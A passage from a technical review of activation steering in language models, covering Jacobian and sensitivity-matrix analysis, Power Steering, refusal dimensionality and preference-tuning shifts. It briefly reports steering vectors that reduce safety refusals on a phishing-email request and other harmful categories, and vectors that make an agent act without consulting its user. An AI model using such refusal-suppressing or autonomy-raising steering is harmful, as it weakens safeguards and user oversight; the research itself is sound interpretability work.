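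This is better evidence about activation variance than the unembedding results because it analyzes the activations themselves and uses vectors shown to steer the model. The two studies also differ in layer, model and extraction method, so their results agree qualitatively but don't count as a replication.

### Why low overlap doesn't locate the needed change

A constant vector can avoid the top components even when most of the change a model needs lies along them. Cai and colleagues give an example with two dimensions, where the first axis is the top principal component. Suppose half of the contexts need the activation to change by (c, 1) and the other half need a change of (−c, 1). The best constant vector, by average squared distance, is the mean of the two:

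½ (c, 1) + ½ (−c, 1) = (0, 1)

The constant vector has zero length along the top component. Each needed change has a squared length of c² along that component and 1 along the second axis, so the constant vector accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + c²) of the needed squared change. If c is 3, that fraction is 10%, and the other 90% lies along the top component. That part varies with the context and averages to zero, so it appears in the covariance of the needed changes but not in their mean.

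The real vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement in test score, whereas 1/(1 + c²) is a share of squared distance. Cai and colleagues caution that the first share can't be converted into the second without further assumptions. A model might answer most questions correctly after receiving only a small part of the teacher's internal changes, so the 85% doesn't show that the vectors are missing little.

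Another of their measurements is less affected by this problem. During reinforcement learning, they compared the model's activations with those of the original model on the same tokens. They summed the squared changes over all tokens before computing the share in the top 10% of components, so opposite changes couldn't cancel. While training was stable, the share stayed well below 10%. In runs that later collapsed, it became erratic before the score fell and kept rising as the score dropped. This suggests that, in successful training, individual changes also mostly lie outside the top components. It doesn't prove that they have to, because training may not make the smallest changes that would produce the same behavior.

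Even if only 1 to 2% of a steering vector's squared length lies in the top components, that part could produce much of the vector's effect if the output is much more sensitive to those components. In one experiment in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the part of a steering vector outside an output-sensitive subspace had 84.6% of the squared length but only 1.0% of the effect.

### What the evidence supports

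For the tasks that Cai and colleagues studied, searching only the top components would miss the best constant steering vectors. But excluding those components narrows the search only slightly, and it doesn't show which of the remaining directions matter. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, excluding the top 10% of components still leaves 1,382, and a random vector already has about 90% of its squared length in those remaining components.

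The evidence also leaves out most behaviors people want to steer. Acharya and colleagues tested word forms and simple word relations, and they list honesty, sarcasm and planning as open cases. Cai and colleagues tested tasks with checkable answers, but didn't validate their findings on training from human feedback, open-ended writing or tasks where a model acts over many turns. Neither study measured how a difference-in-means vector for refusal or honesty overlaps with the activation covariance.

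Such a measurement would need a sampling-noise baseline as well as the isotropic one. If a researcher randomly splits the activations from n refusals into two equal groups and subtracts the group means, the result is sampling noise with covariance 4Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance of those activations. The noise's expected squared length along each component is proportional to that component's eigenvalue, so if the first component explains 90% of the variance, it also accounts for about 90% of the expected squared length. A mean difference computed from few examples could therefore overlap strongly with the top components just because it is noisy. Comparing it with random splits of the same size would show whether this is happening.

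## Which directions of activation space change the output?

At any one input, a language model responds strongly to a push along only a small share of the directions in activation space. Activation variance doesn't identify these directions, and the few measurements available suggest that they change from one input to the next. The relevant matrices are the Jacobian and the sensitivity matrix G.

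### From a push to a changed prediction

A small push ε to an activation shifts the activation at a later layer by about Jε, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers. The singular value decomposition splits J into separate channels:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … are orthogonal unit vectors at the earlier layer, and the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … are orthogonal unit vectors at the later layer. Adding vᵢ to the earlier activation changes the later activation by σᵢuᵢ. Since σ₁ is the largest singular value, a change of a given length at the earlier layer has the largest effect on the later activation when it is along v₁.

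A large shift in the final activation may still leave the prediction nearly unchanged. The sensitivity matrix G = JᵀHJ therefore measures the change in next-token probabilities, which is about ½ εᵀGε for a small shift ε in an earlier layer's activation. Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric because H is the Fisher information of the predicted distribution and the Jacobian J carries it back to the earlier layer.

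A direction can have high variance and no effect on the output, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let an activation have coordinates x, with variance 100, and y, with variance 1, and let the model choose between the tokens "yes" and "no". With two tokens, G = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the probability of "yes" and w holds the derivatives of its log-odds. If the log-odds are 2y and currently zero, then G is 1 along the y axis and 0 along the x axis. The first principal component holds 99% of the variance, but moving the activation along it doesn't change the output. Increasing y by 0.1 raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55%. If the log-odds were 2x instead, the activation covariance would be the same, but only movement along the first component would change the output.

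The comparison also depends on whether pushes are measured by length or in standard deviations. If the log-odds are 0.2x + 2y, a push of a given length changes them ten times as much along y as along x. But x has a standard deviation of 10 and y has a standard deviation of 1, so a push of one standard deviation changes the log-odds by 2 along either axis.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the first point, that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the activation variance. In practice, though, variance and sensitivity may be related. The researchers multiplied several kinds of direction by the Jacobians of four language models on held-out text and averaged the lengths of the results. Principal components of the activations produced much larger responses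 than random directions. In Qwen3-14B, the responses to principal components after the fifth matched those to directions chosen from the averaged Jacobian.

This makes it more plausible that the small part of Cai and colleagues' learned vectors that lies in the top components has a disproportionate effect. But Ostrow and colleagues measured shifts in the final activation, which don't translate directly into changes in probability or behavior.

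### How the response narrows across layers

The Jacobian across several layers is the product of the Jacobians of the individual layers, so small differences between directions compound. Suppose each of 32 layers stretches one axis by a factor of 1.2 and leaves a second axis unchanged. A single layer treats the two almost equally and has an effective rank of 1.97. The product stretches the first axis by a factor of about 340, and its effective rank is barely above 1. (Effective ranks of Jacobians here use the squared singular values.)

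Fernando and Guitchounts measured this narrowing on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for the whole network. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 dimensions, the effective rank is 5.9 for the whole network.

The paper also compares a trained OLMo 3 7B with the same model before training. Training reduced the effective rank of the full product roughly eightfold, from about 326 to 42. The paper describes the reduction as two orders of magnitude, which fits only when the trained network is compared with the last layer of the untrained one, whose effective rank is about 4,006.

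Three features of the method affect how to read these numbers:

- For Llama and for the OLMo products, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values, so no effective rank could exceed 512. Llama's 436 is close to this ceiling and probably too low. The untrained OLMo figure may be too low as well, in which case training reduces the rank by more than eightfold. The cutoff matters much less for 6.7, because a few singular values dominate that product.
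- They ran each layer on one token by itself. The product therefore leaves out any effect that a push has on later tokens through attention.
- The figure of 6.7 applies to a push before the first layer. Researchers often steer in the middle of a model, where fewer layers remain, and the steepest drop in rank occurs in the early layers.

The narrowing depends on learned structure in how layers mix directions, and not only on how strongly they amplify them. In Llama, the overlap between the directions one layer writes to most strongly and those the next layer amplifies most is no greater than chance, except at the last layer. The narrowing therefore doesn't come simply from every layer amplifying the same directions. To find the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts rewrote each layer's averaged Jacobian in a basis where it is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues plus an upper-triangular part, which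 feeds some directions into others. Deleting the upper-triangular part from every layer raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216.

*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine et al., 2026) argues that training pushes simpler networks, such as multilayer perceptrons, toward a few large singular values regardless of the data. The argument doesn't necessarily apply to transformers, which also have attention and a residual stream.

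### How many directions change the probabilities?

Wang and colleagues computed the spectrum of G itself, which includes the final step from activations to probabilities. The table gives median effective ranks over many contexts.

| Model | Layer | Effective rank of G | Share of dimensions | Eigenvalues used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18 | 2.4% | all 768 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 29 | 3.7% | all 768 |
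| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 117 | 15.2% | all 768 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 131 | 17.1% | all 768 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% | top 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% | top 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% | top 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% | top 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% | top 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% | top 50 |

In GPT-2 Small, the rank is lower in earlier layers, as Fernando and Guitchounts found for Jacobian products. In Llama, the rank shows no steady trend across the three layers measured.

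The figures for the two larger models come from only part of the spectrum. Building G exactly for a model of that size takes too much memory and time, so Wang and colleagues multiplied it by 70 random vectors, found the subspace that the results span, and kept the 50 largest eigenvalues within it. An effective rank computed from 50 eigenvalues can't exceed 50, or 1.2% of 4,096 dimensions. In GPT-2's layers 9 and 11, the same cutoff would have cut the measured effective rank by more than half.

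The spread of the 50 computed eigenvalues limits how much variance the cutoff could have left out. At Llama's layer 8, the largest is typically about 12,000 times the smallest. If the method found the 50 largest eigenvalues, none of the other 4,046 can exceed the smallest of these, so together they hold at most about a quarter of the total variance. In the worst case, with that remainder spread evenly, the effective rank would be about 40 instead of 4. At layer 16, where the ratio is about 4,000, the worst-case effective rank is about 300. An even remainder is unlikely, since GPT-2's eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. Still, the measurements are better evidence that the variance is strongly concentrated than that it is concentrated in only four directions.

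The choice of contexts probably lowers the ranks too. Wang and colleagues studied verb endings, and accepted a context only if the three most probable next tokens were all forms of the verbs being studied and had a combined probability of at least 70%. H is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by predicted probability. If three tokens shared all the probability, H would have rank at most 2, and so would G. A context with hundreds of plausible next words could make the model sensitive to many more directions. Even among the accepted contexts, the effective rank varied widely. At GPT-2's layer 11, the middle half of the values ran from 52 to 154.

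### Finding sensitive directions with Power Steering

If a model responds strongly to only a few directions, searching among them might be an efficient way to find steering vectors. Ayyub and Strand do this in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. Their method, Power Steering, finds the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers, without using examples of the desired behavior and its opposite.

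The name comes from power iteration, which finds these vectors without ever building J:

1. Start with a random direction v at the earlier layer.
2. Compute Jv, the shift that a small push along v causes at the later layer.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which takes one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training.
4. Rescale the result to length one, use it as the new v, and repeat.

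Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th right singular vector by σᵢ². If the two largest singular values are 3 and 1 and the starting direction has equal components along both vectors, the first component is 9 times as large as the second after one round and 59,049 times as large after five. To find several vectors at once, the method starts with several directions and makes them orthogonal again after every round. Each round takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so five rounds take about as much as 15, which is little enough to test every pair of layers in a model.

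Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with contrastive vectors on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote to test for risks from advanced AI. They measured the scores of the first answer token and another language model's ratings of full responses. Power Steering changed the tested behaviors more than the contrastive vectors did, and its effects transferred better from one set of questions to another. It performed nearly as well as MELBO, a slower method that uses nonlinear optimization to find vectors with a large effect on a later layer, though MELBO had a modest advantage on full responses.

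These results show that some highly sensitive directions control recognizable behaviors, but not that the most sensitive direction controls the behavior a researcher wants. The singular vectors aren't labeled by behavior and the sign of each is arbitrary, so a researcher has to try several, with both signs, and keep the ones that work. This gives Power Steering an advantage over a single contrastive vector unless the researcher chooses the vectors on different prompts from those used to evaluate them. The singular values measure changes in a later activation, so a vector can rank highly and still have little effect on the output.

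### Why the most sensitive direction may be the wrong one

Power Steering searches for directions that have a large effect of any kind. Wang and colleagues use G to solve a different problem, changing one concept while leaving everything else alone. Let q be the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest. If G has an inverse, the push that raises the score by a given amount while changing the overall prediction least is proportional to G⁻¹q. Multiplying by G⁻¹ shrinks the push along directions to which the output is sensitive.

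For example, let G have eigenvalues 100 and 1 and let q = (1, 1). The push ε = (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by 1 and changes the prediction by ½ εᵀGε ≈ 12.6. The push (0.01, 0.99), which lies almost entirely along the less sensitive axis, raises the score by the same amount but changes the prediction by only about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested this on verb endings by running their method with G and then with the identity matrix instead. For the same change in the concept, the version without G disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more, by median factors of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers, and the difference was not significant at the deepest layers tested in those models.

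In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related matrix in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose a target token for each behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and computed the second derivatives of its loss with respect to the steering vector. The main term in this matrix is the average of G over prompts, multiplied by the squared steering strength. They then split each contrastive vector into a part along the 15 directions of greatest curvature and a part along all the others.

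The 15-dimensional part has only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, but this is more than the isotropic baseline of about 0.4%, so the contrastive vectors align with the sensitive directions more than random vectors would. When Azizi and colleagues steered with this part alone, the model preferred a token for the opposite behavior on 53 to 100% of inputs across all 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer.

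The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Curvature is the same for v and −v, so it can't determine which of the two is harmful. A small push that reduces the target's probability will usually raise it when reversed. The full contrastive vectors also pointed the wrong way at most layers for three of the four behaviors, and their sensitive parts may have inherited the error. The measure also compares two token probabilities under steering without subtracting their difference before steering. More convincingly, removing the sensitive part improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, although it barely changed the vector's length or direction.

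### Do different inputs share the same sensitive directions?

The sensitivity matrix can have low rank at every input even if the sensitive directions differ between inputs. Suppose the output depends only on the first axis of activation space for one input and only on the second for another. Each sensitivity matrix has rank one, but their average has rank two. With five sensitive directions per input, 1,000 inputs could in principle span all 4,096 dimensions of activation space.

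Averaging the Jacobians before analyzing them can hide directions that change the output. If a push along v moves the final activation by u on half of the inputs and by −u on the other half, the averaged Jacobian maps v to zero, even though the push changes the activation on every input. Ostrow and colleagues write the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction as a product of three factors: the average size of the individual responses, their consistency across token positions, and their consistency across contexts. In all four language models they examined, the singular values of individual Jacobians differed clearly from those of the average. A low-rank averaged Jacobian can therefore mean that few directions have a consistent effect, while many others have large effects that vary with the context.

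An averaged Jacobian can also have a long tail of singular values. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fall off rapidly. Yet between 768 and 1,792 of the model's 2,304 dimensions count as "live" rather than "quiet" under the cutoffs the paper tests.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how similar a model's Jacobians are across inputs. It studies Mamba-2, a language model that uses a recurrent memory instead of attention, and compares Jacobians at one random position in each of 200 Wikipedia passages. The average cosine similarity between two Jacobians is 0.03 at layer 0, 0.16 at layer 32 and 0.54 at layer 56, so the model's responses to small activation changes become more alike toward the output.

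The Jacobians' output directions are also shared across inputs much more than their input directions are. At layer 0, the best shared set of 16 output directions holds 66% of the Jacobians' total squared size, while the best shared set of 16 input directions holds only 7.4%. A random set of 16 would hold about 0.6%. The effects of early pushes therefore tend to lie along the same few directions, but the pushes that produce them differ greatly between inputs. The input directions are the ones that matter for steering, because a steering vector is itself a push. Whether transformers show the same asymmetry is an open question.

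There is less evidence on whether transformers share sensitive directions across prompts. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a modified Jacobian that holds each nonlinear operation fixed at its value for the current input. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the top singular vectors in Qwen3-8B correspond to words such as "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Directions this closely tied to one prompt are unlikely to dominate for a prompt about cooking. However, some sensitive directions do work on other prompts. Ayyub and Strand analyzed a single request for a phishing email and found vectors that reduced refusals, including for some other categories of harmful request.

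### Nearly orthogonal vectors with overlapping effects

Low-rank sensitivity means that steering vectors can span many directions and still control only one thing. Suppose a behavior depends on the activation only through its component along one unit vector g. Any vector v then has an effect proportional to gᵀv. Five mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length can each have a cosine of 0.45 with g, so all five change the behavior equally. Their steering covariance has four equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 4, although they all control the same behavior. Wang and colleagues conclude from G that cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two vectors are interchangeable, because vectors that differ only along insensitive directions have almost the same effect.

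In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found a possible case of this in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yap trained classifiers to recognize five traits of AI agents and converted the classifiers' weights into steering vectors. The largest cosine similarity between any two vectors was 0.086. The model then did 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, with the same multiplier for every vector.

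| Steering vector | Layer | Acts without asking the user | Uses other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 21 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 23 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 15 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, including the one for deference. Yap concludes that they mainly shift a single disposition to act independently. The vectors still differed in which tools they led the model to use. With autonomy steering, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

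The largest cosine makes the geometry look more surprising than it is, because most of the vectors belong to different layers. A model can represent the same feature in different directions at different layers, so a low cosine between vectors from different layers is weak evidence that they represent different features. Only the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors share a layer, and their cosine is −0.065.

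The risk-calibration and tool-use vectors also affect behavior less similarly than it appears. A run counts as autonomous whenever the model doesn't ask the user anything, even if it does nothing else. With the risk-calibration vector, 70% of the tasks ended without a tool call, compared with 38% without steering. That vector seems mostly to have suppressed action, whereas the tool-use vector redirected it when applied strongly enough. The classifiers used to derive the two vectors had predicted their traits almost equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation, so a direction can predict a trait without being useful for controlling it.

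Orthogonal vectors aren't always interchangeable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, reports an attempt to replace one such vector with others orthogonal to it. Neither of the two replacements, trained at layers 14 and 15, matched the original's performance.

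## Is one steering direction enough for a behavior?

One vector is often enough to produce a behavior on average, but none of the studies below found one that works on every input. The evidence that a single direction accounts for a whole behavior comes from a few cases, mainly refusals that result from safety training.

### What "one direction is enough" can mean

Let g(x) be the amount by which a steering vector increases the wanted behavior on input x. Researchers who say that one direction is enough may be making any of three claims:

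- Some vector works on average, so the mean of g(x) is large enough to be useful.
- One vector works on every input, so g(x) is positive for nearly all x.
- One vector accounts for the whole behavior, so more directions give no further control, and the behavior disappears without this one.

Suppose a vector raises the probability of a behavior by 30 percentage points on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. The average gain is 18 points, even though the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of inputs. In practice, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found a positive average effect for all seven prompt types it tested, but often the opposite effect on individual examples. To support a claim about every input, a study has to report the distribution of the gain g(x) across inputs.

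A claim about the whole behavior requires testing both whether adding the direction is sufficient to induce the behavior and whether the direction is necessary, by removing the activation's component along it. The two results can differ. If either of two features can trigger a behavior, adding one induces it, but the other can still trigger it when the first is removed. If the behavior needs both features, removing one suppresses it, but adding one alone does not induce it.

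### Searching for a useful vector

A steering vector can look weak because the researcher tested it at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this explains much of the variation between concepts in how well steering seems to work. They studied 20 concepts, such as sounding apathetic or describing everything in terms of cooking, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each concept, they combined 5 pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get 500 activation differences per layer, then steered with the mean difference. They rated the results with a utility score from 0 to 100.

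Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so nine possible strengths give 720 combinations of layer and strength. Robertson and colleagues allowed 50 trials and used a search algorithm that chooses each combination based on earlier results. They then restricted the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment A, the average cosine similarity between pairs of differences. They computed A from activations at the last token of the prompt. With this restriction, the search took an average of 8.2 trials, down from 13.7, to reach 95% of the best utility found. The final utility changed by only 0.16 points on average.

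The restriction noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. A fuller procedure also chooses between ways of building the vector and widens the search when the alignment scores seem unreliable. On their project page, Robertson and colleagues report that this procedure found a stronger vector than ordinary search for 50 of the 60 combinations and never a weaker one. Having more vectors to choose from may account for part of the improvement.

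Some concepts stayed hard to steer even with a better search. To explain them, Robertson and colleagues split the alignment into two parts. Let γ be the average cosine between differences that come from the same question but different prompts, and let λ be the average between differences from different questions. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs share a question, so

A ≈ 0.008γ + 0.992λ

They define granularity as G = γ / A. If γ and λ are both 0.6, then G is 1, and the concept has about the same direction whatever the question. If γ is 0.6 but λ is 0.2, then A is about 0.20 and G is about 3. Different prompts give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question, so the mean vector is a compromise. Granularity has to be read together with A, because G is also 1 when γ and λ are both 0.06 and the differences have almost no common direction.

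Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach a lower best utility (r = −0.46) and take longer to search (r = 0.44). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each measure, so it is a useful warning sign but only weakly predicts the result for any one concept.

These results support the claim that some vector works on average, but only for concepts whose best utility is high. The 95% target is relative to the best vector found, so a search can reach it quickly even for a concept that no vector steers well. The study didn't test a method with several directions on the high-granularity concepts, so their lower ceiling may come from using one vector, or they may be harder to steer by any method.

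### Preference tuning as a nearly constant shift

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. If DPO moved every activation by nearly the same vector, one steering vector could reproduce most of its effect. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the tuned model's.

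These displacements were nearly parallel. Most had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their mean, and the second singular value of the displacement matrix was typically less than a tenth of the first. Moving the original model's activations along the preference direction, up to a moderate strength, improved ratings of its answers and reduced toxicity. Subtracting the average preference vector from the tuned model's activations nearly restored the original behavior.

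Even when the displacement matrix is nearly rank-one, a single direction doesn't capture all of each displacement. A cosine of 0.94 means that about 88% of a displacement's squared length lies along the mean. The second singular value limits any other direction to about 1% of the squared length along the first. If the displacements have similar lengths, the remaining 12% must therefore be spread over more than a dozen directions. Whether those directions matter depends on how sensitive the output is to them, which the displacement matrix doesn't measure.

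Raina and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO pushes the final activation h along e_w − e_l, the difference between the output vectors of a preferred token w and a rejected token l. A token's score is the inner product of h with its output vector, so the gap between the two scores is hᵀ(e_w − e_l). This direction depends on the two tokens, although the paper treats it as universal. For example, the vector from "Sorry" to "Sure" differs from the vector from "dog" to "cat". The theory therefore doesn't predict that the displacements will be nearly parallel, which is an empirical finding. The near-parallel displacements also don't establish the paper's conclusion that DPO changes how a model acts and not what it believes, because a nearly constant shift at the last layer could result from complicated changes in earlier ones.

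In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations at a middle layer from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the original model. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Chaudhury measured how much this changed the log-probability gap between the two responses. Copying a rank-4 approximation of the activations had about the same average effect (161.6) as copying the full activations (160.3).

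The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of variance in the four components, about 15% in the text and a "variance ratio" of 0.986 in the results table. The approximation comes from a singular value decomposition of activations from all tokens, apparently without centering. If so, massive activations could account for a share near 99%, as they do in the middle layers of larger Llama models. A share of 15% would be more typical of ordinary tokens.

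The low-rank structure here is in the tuned model's activations, not in the difference between the two models, which makes the causal result hard to interpret. A rank-4 approximation leaves each token with four coordinates instead of 2,048, which should erase most of what the layer has computed about the text. If the effect stays the same anyway, the four components may encode the preference, or the measure may be detecting something else, such as a difference in response length. A clearer test would add a rank-4 approximation of the difference between the models and check that the patched model still writes normally. It is also unclear whether preference tuning causes the effect, because the paper labels the tuned model's activations as DPO in one place and describes its training as supervised fine-tuning in another.

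### How many directions does refusal need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as a subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off. This must hold both for adding directions to induce the behavior and for removing the subspace to suppress it. A response must also be coherent to count as a success, because a model that produces incoherent text would otherwise seem to have lost the behavior.

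One study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals in general contexts, as when an instruction tells the model to decline harmless requests. For each kind of refusal, the researchers built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from activation differences between contrasting examples.

Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models by this definition. No subspace tested captured general refusal, even with five dimensions. On Llama, control stopped improving at about three dimensions with one method of building the subspace, but removing the subspace was ineffective at every size. On Qwen, removing the subspace changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent. The subspace for safety refusal had little effect on general refusal, so two behaviors that look alike in the output can depend on different directions.

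The number of directions a behavior needs depends on the test. Adding several directions with fixed weights is the same as adding one vector, their weighted sum. If control improves when the subspace grows from one dimension to three, the larger subspace contained a better vector, but the behavior doesn't necessarily need three directions at once. Only the removal test intervenes on several dimensions.

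The answer also depends on how the researcher builds the subspace. For safety refusal, clustering the differences and singular value decomposition without centering both worked on Qwen and Llama. The third method, PCA, worked on Qwen but failed on Llama, probably because centering removes the mean difference.

These three methods may not find the best five dimensions. A trained subspace, or even a single trained vector, might control general refusal where they failed. The tests were also small, with about 50 queries per setting and two models. Wang and colleagues' results therefore don't set a firm lower limit on how many directions refusal needs.

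### Different vectors with similar effects

More than one direction can pass both tests. Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that controlled safety refusal about equally well, and Cai and colleagues found something similar for reasoning. In experiments with orthogonal vectors, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets on science questions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with one vector per steered layer in each set. Used alone, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%.

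The order of these sets is partly reproducible. When Cai and colleagues repeated the procedure with a differently trained teacher, vectors from the same stage resembled each other more than vectors from different stages did. The procedure therefore tends to find some solutions before others, although orthogonal alternatives also work well.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use the Jacobian J from the activation to the output scores to explain why different steering vectors can have the same effect. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so a small push along v + v₀ has the same effect as one along v. This is correct for a single input, but the two vectors are interchangeable on all inputs only if v₀ has no effect on any of them. That is much harder to satisfy if the output scores are sensitive to different directions on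 different inputs. They also estimate the number of directions with no effect from the activation covariance, which doesn't determine J.

In experiments on five traits, including formality and politeness, adding a random unit vector orthogonal to the steering vector made little difference on average (Cohen's d of about 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B). This is expected if random directions have little effect, since both conditions include the original steering vector.

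Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared a difference-in-means vector with one from PCA. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the sentiment scores they produced differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. They conclude that very different vectors can steer equally well. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment, and comparing the two steered models with each other can't rule this out.

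### Why a vector works on one input and fails on another

*Curveball Steering* (2026) gives direct evidence that inputs can need different shifts. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, it computed a separate shift for each activation. The shifts formed clusters, and the distribution of their cosine similarities with the mean-difference vector had several peaks, so no single vector fits every group well. CHaRS, the clustering method described earlier, is designed for this situation.

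Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a more general explanation. They assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but that there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. For a given input, let v_d be the difference between an activation that expresses the target concept and the original activation. v_d is a weighted sum of concept directions, and each term has a part along v_d and a part perpendicular to it. Because the terms add up to v_d, their perpendicular parts must cancel.

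In this hypothesis, v_d is the axis of a cylinder. A "normal plane" at right angles to the axis contains the target concept's perpendicular part and the main perpendicular direction of the other concepts. A steering vector averaged over many inputs rarely points exactly along the axis for any one of them, so it also pushes sideways in this plane. The sideways push helps the target concept in some "sensitive sectors" of the plane, but in others it favors competing concepts, and the target appears late or not at all.

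A small example shows why the helpful sector can't be read off v_d. Let the target concept be a = (0.8, 0.6), and let two other concepts be b = (0.8, −0.6) and c = (0, 1). Then v_d = (1.6, 0) can arise in at least two ways:

a + b = (1.6, 0)

0.5a + 1.5b + 0.6c = (1.6, 0)

In the sum a + b, only the target contributes upward, so an upward push should strengthen it. In the other mixture, c contributes 0.6 upward and the target only 0.3, so the same push mostly strengthens c. Steering can therefore affect two inputs differently even when they share the same v_d and receive the same steering vector. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

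To look for the cylinder in a real model, they optimized 20 steering vectors for each input, with length limits from 0.1 to 2 times the length of v_d. They then applied PCA to each input's 20 vectors, so each analysis used the steering covariance for one input. Across 2,451 such analyses in Gemma-2B, covering 99 concepts, the first component explained 79% of the variance on average, and the first three explained 95%.

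This concentration comes partly from the initialization. All 20 vectors started as scaled copies of v_d, so the first component would have explained 100% of the variance before optimization. The optimizer then moved them off that line in 30 steps. The 79% means that the best vectors for one input look similar at different strengths. Because each analysis covers only one input, it provides no evidence that different inputs share a direction.

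A comparison with random directions is more informative. Gao and colleagues built one cylinder from the optimized vectors and another from random directions, and measured how much the average loss varied over each. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target text.

| Variation in average loss | Optimized directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
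| Around the normal plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The optimized plane has more structure than a random one, but moving around it changes the average loss only about a twelfth as much as moving along the axis. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because models are insensitive to most of them.

The team then shrank the part of an ordinary steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. The concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. On average, the perpendicular part therefore makes steering both stronger and more damaging.

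Finally, they recorded the steering strength at which the target concept first appeared for each input. Inputs with similar difference vectors were no more likely to respond at similar strengths (r = −0.034). In a talk about the work, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) concludes that aggregate trends are reliable but single outcomes are not.

Single outcomes may still be predictable in principle despite this result. The measured strength at which a concept first appears depends on short generated texts and another model's judgment, and noise in either would pull the correlation toward zero. The theorem also covers only predictions from v_d and the steering vector, so other information, such as the sensitivity matrix at that input, might help.

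### When no fixed shift can work

A fixed steering vector cannot make some changes, even when they involve only one direction. Suppose a model stores an attribute as +1 or −1 along a unit vector u, and the task is to reverse it. Activations at +1 need a shift of −2u, and activations at −1 need a shift of +2u. Any fixed shift that moves one group closer to its target value moves the other group farther from its own. But the shift −2(uᵀh)u works for both groups, because its sign depends on the activation h. Every shift is still a multiple of u, so the intervention has rank one.

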